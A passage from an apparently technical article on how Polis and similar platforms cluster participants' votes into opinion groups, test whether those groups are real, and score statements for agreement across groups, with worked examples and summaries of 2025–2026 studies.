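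Now suppose person 3 never sees Z. The other five votes on Z have a mean of (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2, so Polis fills the gap with −0.2, which becomes zero after centring. Recalculating the components gives these positions:

| | First axis | Second axis | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | 1.83 | −0.30 | 1.85 |
| Person 3, before scaling | 1.21 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| Person 3, after scaling by √(4/3) | 1.40 | 0.84 | 1.63 |
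| Persons 4, 5 and 6 | −1.62 | −0.04 | 1.62 |

One missing vote has pulled person 3 towards the centre, and the scaling closes only half of the gap in distance. The missing vote has also created the second axis, even though nobody's opinion has changed. With complete votes, all the variation lay along one line.

The scaling can also overshoot. If person 3 had missed U instead of Z, the filled-in value would have been +1, the same vote everyone else cast. Person 3 would have stayed at 1.73 until the scaling moved them to 2.00, further out than people who had voted on every statement. A unanimous statement can affect the map only in this way.

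### From the map to the groups

Polis first runs k-means with K set to 100. These small clusters serve mainly to reduce the amount of data that the display needs when new votes arrive. It then groups them with k-means again, for each K from 2 to 5, and picks the K with the best silhouette coefficient. For one person, the silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of their own group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the person sits well inside a separate group, and a negative score means that they are closer to another one. The coefficient for a partition is the average over everyone.

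In the small case with Z missing, the map has only three distinct positions, so people can be split into either two groups or three. With two groups, persons 4 to 6 score 1, persons 1 and 2 score 0.82, and person 3 scores (3.15 − 1.22)/3.15 = 0.61, for an average of 0.88. With three groups, person 3 is alone and scores 0 by convention, while the other five score 1, for an average of 0.83. The two-group split scores higher, but a single missing vote nearly produced a third "opinion group" that did not reflect a distinct opinion.

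The best K can switch back and forth while votes are still coming in, so Polis changes the number of groups only after the same K has come out best at least four times in a row. This keeps the display steady but doesn't make the groups more accurate. Because the smallest K it considers is 2, Polis always reports at least two groups, even when participants' opinions vary continuously and form no distinct clusters. Small and colleagues put the lower limit for useful results at dozens of people and tens of statements.

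### Describing the groups and choosing the next statement

To describe a group, Polis looks for statements on which its members vote differently from everyone else. It estimates the probability that a member of group g casts vote v on statement c as

P_v(g, c) = (1 + N_v(g, c)) / (2 + N(g, c))

where N_v(g, c) counts the members who cast that vote and N(g, c) counts all who voted on the statement. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to ½ when there are no votes and keep small groups from producing rates of exactly 0 or 1. The representativeness of the vote is the group's estimate divided by the estimate for everyone outside it.

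For agreement with R in group A, this gives 55/62 = 0.89 inside and 3/42 = 0.07 outside, a ratio of 12.4. For P the ratio is 1.0. Polis multiplies the ratio by a test statistic so that large ratios based on a handful of votes don't dominate. It then shows the highest-scoring statements as typical of the group. P would never appear in a description of A or B, though most people in both groups accept it. Polis finds such statements with a separate score, the group-aware consensus.

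Polis picks the next statement for each person at random, with the probability of each statement proportional to its priority:

Priority(c) = [P_a(c) × (1 − P_p(c)) × (1 + E(c)) × (1 + 2^(3 − N(c)/5))]²

P_a and P_p are the estimated rates of agreement and passing among all participants, and N is the number of votes so far. E, the statement's "extremity", is the distance from the centre of the map to an imaginary person who agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. E is high for statements that help place people on the map and zero for a statement like U.

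The last factor raises the priority of new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 2 after fifteen and almost exactly 1 after fifty. A new statement has P_a and P_p of ½ and an extremity of 0, so its priority is (½ × ½ × 1 × 9)² ≈ 5.1. If 100 people then vote on it, 80 agree, 5 pass and its extremity stays at 0, its priority falls to about 0.56.

The passing factor is meant to hold back unclear or irrelevant statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a debate over whether the factor also holds back expert opinion, because people may pass on statements written in technical language.

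The agreement factor uses the pooled rate, so it favours the larger group. In the ministry's case, a statement accepted by all of A and nobody in B would have P_a = 61/102, while the reverse would give 41/102. After squaring, this factor alone makes A's statement 2.2 times as likely to appear. Extremity partly offsets A's advantage, because agreeing with a less popular statement moves a person further from the average vote. Small and colleagues call the formula "somewhat ad hoc" and acknowledge that it undermines the scaling for missing votes. That scaling assumes the statements a person has seen are typical of the rest, but the formula tends to show divisive statements first.

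### Other ways to find groups

Hierarchical clustering works for people as well as countries, and suits cases where the analyst expects groups within groups. The Moral Machine's Western cluster, for instance, contained a Scandinavian branch and an English-speaking one. K-means doesn't show this nesting. But hierarchical clustering never undoes a merger, so an early mistake stays in the result. The standard version also compares every pair, which requires 8,385 distances for 130 countries and about five billion for 100,000 participants.

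Latent class models, a type of mixture model, assume that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with its own probability of accepting each statement. The model estimates these probabilities along with the size of each group. It then gives each person a probability of membership:

P(group k | votes) ∝ (size of k) × (product over statements of the probability, in k, of the vote cast)

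For someone who accepts P and Q but rejects R and S, the ministry's figures give a product of 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0405 for A and 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0057 for B. The person therefore belongs to A with a probability of 88%, whereas k-means would assign them entirely to one group. If they had never voted on Q, the model would leave out that factor, and the probability would drop to 74%. A missing vote thus makes the assignment less certain, and the model doesn't need to fill it in.

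This makes latent class models a good choice when many votes are missing or many people fall between camps. But they assume that votes are missing for reasons unrelated to how the person would have voted, and that votes within a group are independent of one another. R and S, which are nearly opposites, probably violate the second assumption. When opinions lie along a continuous scale rather than in separate camps, one-dimensional rater models fit better than any grouping.

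Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, suits a few dozen carefully chosen people. Each participant sorts the same statements into a grid that runs from "most disagree" to "most agree", usually with few places at the ends and many in the middle. The analyst then correlates the participants' grids and extracts a few typical ways of sorting, each of which represents a viewpoint. Interviews often follow, so the ministry could learn why people hold a view. But the method can't show how common each viewpoint is. Like any ranking, the grid also doesn't record whether people accept a statement, so two groups may place it equally high even if they don't both accept it.

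Network community detection treats people as points and links those who vote alike. It looks for communities with more links inside them than chance would produce, often by maximising a score called modularity:

Σ over communities of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the total weight of all links, L is the weight of the links inside a community, and d is the sum of its members' link weights. In the six-person case with complete votes, each link's weight is the number of statements on which two people agree. Without U, the split into two groups of three scores 0.5. With U, everyone is linked to everyone else, and the score falls to 0.23. The best split is still the same, but the shared statement now makes the groups count as less separate, which it can't do on the Polis map.

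This approach suits data that already consist of links, such as who endorses whose proposals. It also works with sparse votes, because two people who voted on no statements in common have no link, but analysts should then adjust each link's weight for the number of statements both people voted on. However, it can merge small communities into larger ones and find communities even in random networks.

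## Checking whether the groups are real

K-means looks for the division into K groups that puts people closest to the centre of their own group. It produces groups even when opinions shade gradually from one extreme to the other. Suppose a hundred people are evenly spaced along a line. With K = 2, k-means cuts the line in the middle, which reduces the total squared distance between people and their group's centre by three quarters compared with a single group. The average silhouette, the score that Polis uses to choose K, is just over 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. Yet the cut separates person 50 from person 51, who is one place away, and groups person 50 with person 1, who is 49 places away.

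Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (Blanchard, Jaffe and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) starts from the statistician David Pollard's theorem that the k-means centres settle on fixed points as a sample grows, provided that the variance is finite. Votes of +1, 0 and −1 always have finite variance. But the theorem doesn't require the population to contain groups, so a huge sample from the line would only fix the position of the cut more exactly.

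### K-means on data with and without groups

Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, tested the method on five simulated datasets whose structure they knew, each with 2,000 cases and six variables. They tried a range of K, typically from 2 to 10. They then did the same with answers from 8,360 university students to six anxiety questionnaires.

| Data | K with the best silhouette | Silhouette | Match between runs |
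|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 10 | about 0.13 | 0.33 |
| One bell curve, unrelated variables | 7 | about 0.12 | 0.34 |
| One bell curve, correlated variables | 2 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Five well-separated groups | 5 | 0.82 | not reported |
| Five cell types, two of them similar | 2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Students' anxiety scores | 2 | 0.31 | 0.999 |

The last column shows how similar the groups were across runs of k-means from different random starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more similar than chance. The correlated bell curve resembles opinion data most closely, because people who hold one view often hold related ones. It contains no groups, but k-means split it into the same two halves every time.

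The students also split into two groups, of 4,237 and 4,123 people, and one group scored higher on all six questionnaires. Pinto and colleagues therefore read the result as a gradient from less to more anxious. Their comparison makes this reading plausible but doesn't prove it, because the silhouette score of a bell curve depends on how strongly its variables correlate, and they designed the simulation to resemble psychological data in general.

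The evenly spaced line has a higher silhouette score than the five cell types, which really are distinct, so no fixed cutoff can separate real groups from arbitrary cuts. Differences between the groups don't prove that they are real either. K-means chooses groups that differ as much as possible, so a significance test on the same answers will find differences even in data without groups. Polis's lists of statements typical of each group aren't proof for a similar reason, since two halves of a continuous scale would also have such lists.

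### Comparing with simulated votes

To find out what silhouette to expect without groups, an analyst can create votes that contain none. The simplest way is to shuffle the votes on each statement among the people who voted on it. Every statement keeps its rate of agreement, but any link between one statement and another disappears. The analyst runs the whole procedure on the shuffled votes, including the choice of K, and repeats this N times. The p-value is then

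p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (N + 1)

*Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) applied this test, with N = 1,000, to features of the knotted cords the Inka used to keep records. The real records had a silhouette of 0.062, and the shuffled ones averaged 0.259. The clusters in the real data were less distinct than those in the shuffled data, so they were not evidence that there are different types of cord.

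Shuffling is too weak a test for opinions. In the ministry's case, 56 people accept R (a doctor may help a patient to die) and 44 accept S (ending a patient's life is always wrong). If these votes were unrelated, about 25 people would accept both, but at most 8 do. A silhouette higher than those of the shuffled votes might reflect only that R and S are related, which is clear from their wording.

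A better comparison uses simulated people who differ along one continuous scale. The chance that person i accepts statement j might be

1 / (1 + e^−(aⱼθᵢ + dⱼ))

where θᵢ is the person's position on the scale, dⱼ reflects how popular the statement is, and aⱼ how strongly votes on it depend on position. With a = 2 and d = 0, a person at θ = 1 accepts the statement 88% of the time and a person at θ = −1 only 12%. The analyst estimates a and d from the real votes and draws new positions from a single bell curve. Reusing the participants' own estimated positions would carry any real gap between camps into the simulation. After blanking out the same cells that are empty in the real matrix, the analyst runs the full procedure again, many times over.

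If the real silhouette is no higher than most of the simulated ones, a single scale is enough to explain it. A higher silhouette rules out this scale, but people may still vary continuously along two scales, or several statements may repeat one claim. The analyst should therefore remove near-duplicate statements first and also simulate two scales.

A similar-looking test, which shuffles the cluster labels and leaves the data unchanged, is almost useless. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) used this test. The original labels had a silhouette of 0.318 and the shuffled labels averaged −0.122, with p = 0.0099, the lowest value that 100 shuffles can give. But k-means chooses labels that make each group compact, so random labels will almost never do as well, and even the two halves of the evenly spaced line would pass easily.

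### Resampling, and measuring how far groupings match

The next check is whether the same people end up together when the data change. Group numbers can't answer this, because group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next. The adjusted Rand index compares pairs of people instead. For two partitions of n people, let

- T be the number of pairs that share a group in both partitions,
- U and V be the numbers of pairs that share a group in the first and in the second partition,
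- E = UV / [n(n − 1)/2] be the value of T expected by chance, given the group sizes.

Then

ARI = (T − E) / [(U + V)/2 − E]

Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. For example, the index can compare the ministry's opinion groups with religion. Group A had 15 religious people and 45 others, and group B had 35 and 5. This gives T = 105 + 990 + 595 + 10 = 1,700, U = 2,550, V = 2,450 and E ≈ 1,262, so the index is 438/1,238, or 0.35. Guessing opinion groups from religion would be right for 80 of the 100 people, but 50 could be right by luck, and the index allows for this.

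*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) describes two ways to resample people. In one, the analyst clusters a random 70% of them and trains a classifier to predict their groups, then clusters the remaining 30% separately and compares the resulting groups with the classifier's predictions. In the other, the analyst clusters many random subsamples and records how often each pair of people lands in the same group. In a stable partition, these frequencies are close to 0 or 1. Intermediate frequencies identify people who move between groups from one subsample to another, and a consultation could report how many there are.

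The analyst should also repeat the clustering after dropping a random half of the statements, since they too are a sample of what people might have been asked. If the groups change, they depend on that particular list. Different wordings of the same claim should be kept or dropped together, because if only some are dropped, the rest will preserve the original groups.

Instability is evidence against a set of groups, but even stable groups may mean little, as the correlated bell curve shows. *Partitioning Israeli Municipalities into Politically Homogeneous Cantons* (2026) grouped towns by their votes in five elections, and one method produced almost the same map each time, with an index of 0.992. That method relied mainly on which towns were neighbours, which didn't change between elections, so its stability was weak evidence of lasting political divisions. Another method, which started from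 the voting data, scored 0.954, and this is better evidence that the divisions lasted.

### Changing the method, and looking outside the votes

K-means tends to find round groups of similar spread, so an analyst should also try a method with different assumptions. For Polis data, the open-source library *red dwarf* runs both the standard Polis procedure and alternatives such as HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and can leave some people ungrouped. The analyst can also fit a latent class model with a single class, to get a one-group result to compare with the others.

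The rule for choosing K also affects the result. *A Comparative Analysis of Clustering Algorithms for Characterizing Surface Ocean Variability* (2026) chose the K at which the silhouette curve bends, rather than the K with the highest silhouette, to keep more detail. In a simulation with five types of cells, Pinto and colleagues got two groups from ordinary k-means and four from a version that compares the direction of scores rather than the distance between them. An analyst who finds only a broad division may therefore have missed real groups inside it.

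Outside information can help if the analyst didn't use it to form the groups. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) sorted members of the 1984 US Congress by their votes, found five clusters and compared them with party labels. The two main groups of Republicans differed mostly over missile and anti-satellite programmes, so a partition can be informative where it differs from the known labels. A match with the labels doesn't prove that the groups are real, because two halves of a left–right scale would match party quite well without being separate groups.

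A more demanding check for a consultation is to hold back some statements and predict how people voted on them. If group membership improves predictions based on each person's position on the scale, the groups contain information beyond that position.

### When to report no groups

An analyst should report groups only if the real votes give a clearly higher silhouette than the one-scale simulations, for instance higher than 95% of them, and if separate halves of the sample agree more about who belongs together than they do in the simulated votes. Comparing stability with the simulations is better than setting a fixed cut-off on the Rand index, because votes from a smooth scale can pass one.

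With few participants or few votes each, these tests may miss real groups, so an analyst who finds none can report only that the data can't settle the question. With plenty of data, the analyst can describe the scale itself and report how widely each statement is accepted at several points along it, so readers can still see who objects. A cross-group score based on two halves of the scale would depend on where the analyst divided it.

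Few platforms offer this option. Society Speaks, which uses its own version of the Polis method, claims to show groups only when the answers "really fall into camps" and to check every set of groups for stability. It also allows groups from as few as seven people and 20 votes, which is very little data for either check.

### What happened in 119 Polis conversations

Gelauff examined how groups formed in real Polis consultations. He collected 271 consultations and analysed 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. The median consultation had 332 participants and 128 statements. Polis divides participants into two to five groups, and he compared the number it reported with the number he got by applying its rules from scratch to the final votes.

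| Groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

The two numbers matched in 70 of 112 conversations. The recomputed number was higher in 33 and lower in 9, and Gelauff doesn't claim that it is more correct. The large share of two-group results is weak evidence that publics fall into two camps, because two is the lowest number available and is also what Pinto and colleagues got from a correlated bell curve.

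Gelauff couldn't recover the groups Polis reported "in any meaningful way". During a consultation, Polis starts each update from the previous update's axes, group centres and number of groups, so its result depends on the order in which votes and moderators' decisions arrived. The exported files contain only the final state. Random starting points were not the cause, since six different ones gave exactly the same grouping in 97.8% of cases across 180 conversations. An outsider who downloads the votes can therefore produce a reasonable grouping but can't check the published one. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes. Those who do need to check how votes are coded, because the Polis database stores an agreement as −1 and the exported files store it as +1.

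The votes used to form the groups also depend on which statements people saw. Under the routing formula, a statement that all ten voters accepted has 121 times the priority of one with equal extremity that all ten rejected. At 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. Early pass votes can also keep a statement from being shown for a long time. Unpopular statements therefore collect fewer votes, and the analyst knows less about who rejects them.

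Polis hasn't always used this formula. It showed statements with equal probability until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment on how routing affects the results, but an analyst would first have to find out which conversations the bug affected.

In the median conversation, the organiser wrote 23 statements before voting began, and these "seeds" made up 17.6% of the final list. The seeds were more contentious than the statements participants added. A majority accepted 70.1% of the seeds, compared with 84.2% of the approved statements from participants. Disagreements made up 29.4% of votes on the seeds and 17.0% of votes on participants' statements. Since only disputed statements separate people on the map, the seeds may have a disproportionately large effect on the groups. The statements moderators rejected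 had drawn more passes than others but not significantly more disagreement, so there is no clear sign that moderators tended to remove what people disagreed with.

Some of the recorded agreement is also automatic, because Polis enters an "agree" vote for anyone who submits a statement, without asking them. To check whether authors agree with their own statements, Gelauff predicted their votes from their earlier ones and the correlations between other people's votes. He could do this for 6,980 of 14,105 statements, and he predicted disagreement for 18.5% of them. Some of these predictions will be wrong, so the figure isn't a count of false votes. On average, authors leaned further towards their own statement than towards the next one they voted on. But someone may submit a claim to see how others respond. An analyst can avoid the problem by deleting the automatic votes.

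Most people saw only a small part of the discussion. Gelauff distinguishes conversations in which participants tended to vote on nearly every available statement from open-ended ones, where new statements kept arriving. The median open-ended conversation had 208 statements, and its participants typically cast 27 votes in their first session, covering 15% of the statements open to them. The median conversation of the first kind had 85 statements, and participants typically cast 33 votes, covering 93%. Only 8.5% of participants could be shown to have returned for a second session. In a typical open-ended conversation, then, most of the numbers behind the map are averages that Polis filled in, so the stability tests matter most there.

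Gelauff calls it plausible but unconfirmed that a short list makes people vote more, because nobody randomly assigned conversations to have short or long lists. Organisers who keep the list short may differ in other ways, such as whom they invite. One Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119 conversations, and Gelauff found the sample by searching for public mentions, so the percentages don't describe all Polis conversations. The exports seldom record when moderators acted or what each person was shown, which limits what anyone can infer about causes.

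### Using two groups to measure polarization

Forcing people into two groups can still be useful if nobody takes the halves for natural camps. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, always set K to 2 and ask how the two clusters compare from one survey to another. They rescale every answer to run from 0 to 1 and calculate three numbers:

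- Separation: the distance between the clusters' mean answers, averaged over all issues.
- Dispersion: the average distance between people's answers and the mean of their own cluster. A low value means that the clusters are cohesive.
- Equality-of-Size: −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the clusters' shares of the sample. It is 1 for equal clusters and approaches 0 as one takes over.

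Polarization is greatest when Separation and Equality-of-Size are high and Dispersion is low. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the ministry's groups differ by 0, 0.6, 0.85 and 0.85 on P, Q, R and S. The average difference gives a Separation of 0.58, while Dispersion is 0.21 and Equality-of-Size is 0.97. Adding more statements like P, on which the groups don't differ, would lower Separation even if nobody changed their mind, so comparisons over time should use the same statements.

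Young and colleagues applied the measure to ten waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, using the same 14 issues in each. From 1988 to 2024, Separation rose from 0.22 to 0.36, while Dispersion and Equality-of-Size barely changed. The sustained increase came between 2008 and 2020, followed by a slight fall. The left-leaning cluster shifted further left, while the right-leaning one hardly moved on average.

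Two checks support the trend. First, the distances between self-described Democrats and Republicans, and between liberals and conservatives, also rose from 2008 to 2020. Those distances can grow just because people get better at choosing the party that fits their views, but clustering people by their opinions avoids this problem. Second, clustering the answers directly, without first reducing them to principal components, gave almost identical scores (a correlation of at least 0.995).

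None of this shows that Americans form two separate groups. Separation can also rise if opinions on different issues begin to line up along one scale, with no gap in the middle. Young and colleagues warn that k-means puts everyone in one cluster or the other, including the many people who would not place themselves in either camp. But the measure does show that common ground can disappear. In 1988, the two clusters had almost the same average position on abortion, and by 2024 they were far apart.

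## Scoring agreement across groups

An analyst who has usable groups, either opinion groups that passed these checks or parties known in advance, can calculate each group's rate of agreement with each statement. To rank the statements, the analyst has to combine each statement's rates into one number, and the formula affects which statements rank highest.

### Multiplying the rates or taking the lowest

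Polis multiplies them. Its score, group-aware consensus, appears in the 2021 paper by Small and colleagues as

C(c) = product over groups g of (1 + A(g, c)) / (2 + N(g, c))

where A(g, c) is the number of people in group g who agree with statement c, and N(g, c) is the number who voted on it. N includes passes, so a pass lowers the score exactly as much as a disagreement does.

Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya and elsewhere, takes the lowest rate instead. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, write this as

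a_min(s) = min over groups G of a(s, G)

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. Without Polis's added 1 and 2, the ministry's four statements score as follows:

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Pooled | Product | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (pain relief) | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Q (refusing treatment) | 100% | 40% | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
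| R (help to die) | 90% | 5% | 0.56 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| S (always wrong) | 10% | 95% | 0.44 | 0.095 | 0.10 |

Q led P by one vote when the groups were pooled, but P is well ahead of Q on both of these scores. Neither formula uses the sizes of the groups, so the last two columns would not change if 40 people from A and 60 from B had taken part, with the same rates inside each group.

The added 1 and 2 barely change the scores here, which are 0.548 for P and 0.398 for Q. They matter a lot when a group has cast few votes. For example, a group that has not voted counts as ½. If all 60 people in A accept a new statement that nobody in B has seen, it scores 61/62 × ½ = 0.49 and ranks above Q, although nobody knows what B thinks of it. An organiser should leave such statements out of the ranking until every group has had a fair chance to vote on them.

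With two groups, the product of the agreement rates and the lower rate usually rank statements in much the same way. If the lower rate is m, the product lies between m² and m. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the lower rate on Polis data and reports that it closely tracks the product. The two scores can disagree, though, because multiplying lets a high rate in one group make up for a low rate in the other. A statement with rates of 100% and 60% has a product of 0.60, and one with 70% in both groups has 0.49, so the first has the higher product even though its lower rate is 10 points below the second's.

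The same paper mentions a third score, p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), which is also high when both groups reject a statement. Suppose 90% of each group rejects "A hospital may end a patient's life without asking." The product p_A × p_B is 0.01, but the third score is 0.82. A shared rejection often expresses a shared value, and the two main scores don't detect it unless somebody also submits the opposite claim.

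*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no positive link between ambiguity and the lower group rate in any of four Polis datasets. One might have expected vague statements to do well on all these scores, since each group can read its own meaning into them.

### What a small group's veto costs

The Computational Democracy Project designed the product of the groups' smoothed agreement rates so that one small, united group can keep a statement's score low even when every other group supports the statement unanimously. Suppose a hundred people form groups of 55, 40 and 5. Everyone in the two large groups accepts statement V, and all five people in the small group reject it. V scores 56/57 × 41/42 × 1/7 = 0.14. Statement W is accepted by 60% of each group and scores 34/57 × 25/42 × 4/7 = 0.20. W therefore ranks above V, although 95 people accept V and only 60 accept W. If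 statements were scored by their lowest unsmoothed group agreement rate instead, W would score 0.60 and V would score zero.

This is the right answer if the question is which values everyone shares. The five might be severely disabled patients who fear pressure to die, and support from the other 95 people does not make V a value that those patients hold. The score causes problems when an organiser uses it to decide what to do, because blocking a statement usually leaves the present law in place, which suits some participants better than others. A small group that likes the present law can protect it by rejecting every proposal, including ones its members could accept.

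Small groups also produce unreliable acceptance rates, and this especially affects the lowest rate. Suppose ten groups of 20 people each come from populations in which exactly 80% accept a statement. The lowest rate among the ten samples will average about 66%. The more groups an analyst checks, the more good statements will fail by chance.

From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn people away, so they needed a method that gave each side equal influence regardless of turnout. Scoring each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group does this. But nobody can vote on every statement, so Remesh, the platform they used, predicts the missing votes. The team also divided people by traits such as age, gender and religiosity, so a statement that both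 Israelis and Palestinians supported could be dropped because of a low and possibly mistaken prediction for one subgroup. They therefore added a second set of statements, chosen by a method used in X's Community Notes that doesn't need fixed groups.

After further drafting and a final vote, every statement in the results had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side. The participants were all peacebuilders, so the figure does not estimate support among Israelis and Palestinians in general.

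### The same votes, divided differently

Splitting a group can also reverse the ranking of two statements, even if nobody changes a vote. For example, two groups of equal size might each accept statement X at a rate of 80%, while 100% of the first group and 60% of the second accept statement Y. An analyst then splits the first group into two halves. Everyone in one half accepts X, but only 60% of the other half does. Both halves accept Y unanimously.

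| | Rates, two groups | Product | Lowest | Rates, three groups | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Y | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Going from two groups to three changes the leader on the product from X to Y. On the lowest rate, X's clear lead becomes a tie. Y would have led on the lowest rate too if the analyst had made a separate group of the fifth of the first group who reject X, since X's lowest rate would then be zero.

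Splitting a group cannot raise either score. The group's rate is an average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part must be at or below it. If 80% of each part accepts a statement, the product still falls, because one factor of 0.8 becomes two. A statement that 80% of every group accepts scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so products from consultations with different numbers of groups should not be compared directly. Taking the square root with two groups and the fifth root with five gives 0.8 both times. This makes the consultations comparable, but it doesn't change the order of statements within either one, so X and Y would still swap places.

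Such swaps would matter less if the partition were stable, but Gelauff often could not reproduce even the number of groups that Polis had reported. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, measured how a different partition changes the scores. Using the groups that Polis had exported for a consultation with 371 statements, they reproduced Polis's scores almost exactly. They then formed the groups themselves, following Polis's method as closely as they could but clustering the final votes in one go. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.773, so roughly one pair of statements in nine changed order. One statement's score moved by 0.565, over half the length of the scale.

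### Splitting people by every other statement

Blair and colleagues conclude that no single partition should carry this much weight. Every statement already divides people into those who accept it and those who don't, so they use all of these divisions. To score statement x, they take another statement y, ask how widely x is accepted on each side of y, and combine the two rates. They repeat this for every y and average the results:

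B(x) = (1/m) × sum over statements y of b(a₁, a₂; w)

Here m is the number of statements, w is the share of people who accept y, a₁ is the rate of agreement with x among those people, and a₂ is the rate among everyone else. The function b, which they call a split evaluator, could be the product, the lower rate or something new.

The ministry can score Q this way. Suppose that inside A and inside B, people's votes on one statement are unrelated to their votes on another. Then the rates for Q are:

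| People split by | Accept Q, among those who accept the other statement | Accept Q, among those who reject it | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 76% | 76% | 0.76 |
| R | 98% | 48% | 0.48 |
| S | 48% | 98% | 0.48 |

Q averages 0.57. P has 75% on both sides of every split and averages 0.75, so it still wins. (The formal definition also splits people by x itself. With the lower rate this adds a zero, which reduces every statement's score in the same proportion.)

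Blair and colleagues show that a scoring method averages over splits in this way if and only if it meets three conditions. Election additivity requires that when an analyst merges two lists of statements, a statement's score on the merged list is the average of its scores on the two lists, weighted by their lengths. Anonymity requires that scores don't depend on who cast which votes. Homogeneity requires that copying every participant the same number of times leaves the scores unchanged.

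The proof uses additivity to break the score into separate scores for each y. Anonymity means each of these can depend only on four counts: how many people accept both x and y, only x, only y, or neither. Homogeneity turns the counts into shares, and the four shares contain the same information as a₁, a₂ and w.

Few people would object to anonymity or homogeneity. The result depends mainly on additivity, which is open to dispute because it excludes any method that looks at several statements together, as Polis does when it draws its map. Suppose four equal groups hold the four possible combinations of views on y and z, and x appeals only to people who vote the same way on both. Two of the groups then accept x unanimously and the other two reject it unanimously. But x has the support of half the people on each side of the split over y, and the same is true for z, so averaging over splits would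 treat x as equally popular everywhere.

The score also depends on which other statements are on the list. If y is unrelated to the dispute over x, both sides of y accept x at the pooled rate, as happens above when people are split by their answers to P and scored on Q. If participants added 53 more statements unrelated to the division between A and B, Q's average would rise to just over 0.75 and Q would overtake P. When most statements on a long list are irrelevant to the dispute, the score is close to pooled agreement.

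Blair and colleagues accept that their method depends on the statements reflecting the real divisions. They expect contentious issues to attract more statements and moderators to remove off-topic ones. They also suggest giving less weight to platitudes, with people or a language model rating how substantial each statement is. That would help, but the raters would then influence which disputes count.

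### Even support or more links between groups

An even spread of support also means something different under the product than under the lowest rate. Blair and colleagues give the example of a group of 70 people, a group of 30, and a statement that 60 of the 100 accept.

| Who accepts it | Rates | Product | Lowest rate | Pairs across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 18 | 60%, 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 756 |
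| 30 and 30 | 43%, 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 900 |

The lowest rate is highest when support is proportional to the size of the groups, a principle Blair and colleagues call proportionality. The product is highest when equal numbers of supporters come from each group. They call this principle connectivity because an equal split also creates the most pairs of supporters from different groups. The product ranks the second row higher even though 40 of the 70 people in the larger group don't accept the statement, which should concern anyone looking for shared values.

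For each principle they propose a split evaluator. The one for connectivity is pairwise disagreement:

b = 4 × w a₁ × (1 − w) a₂

Pairwise disagreement counts the pairs of supporters on opposite sides of y and scales the count to lie between 0 and 1. Unlike Polis's product, it takes group sizes into account. If 30 people from each group accept a statement, Polis gives it 0.43 when the groups have 70 and 30 members and 0.36 when they have 50 each. The two cases differ only in which groups the 40 opponents belong to. One could argue that opponents from both groups are a worse sign than opponents from one, or that a large united bloc of opponents is worse. Blair and colleagues don't favor either view, and their measure gives 0.36 in both cases.

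The name comes from another way to calculate it. Apart from a constant, a statement's overall score equals

(share of people who accept it)² × (average disagreement among those people)

where the disagreement between two people is the share of all statements on which their votes differ. If 80% accept a statement and its supporters differ from one another on 20% of statements, it gets 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128. If 50% accept it and its supporters differ on 40%, it gets 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. A "harmonic" variant leaves out the square and reverses the order, 0.16 to 0.20, so it suits an organiser who cares more about the variety of supporters than about their number.

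For proportionality, Blair and colleagues use a family of averages called p-means:

b = (w a₁^p + (1 − w) a₂^p)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1

When p = 1, this is pooled agreement. As p falls, the lower rate counts for more, and in the limit of minus infinity it is all that counts. At p = 0 the formula becomes a₁^w × a₂^(1−w). Applied directly to the ministry's groups A and B, it gives:

| p | P | Q |
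|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled agreement) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| minus infinity (lowest rate) | 0.75 | 0.40 |

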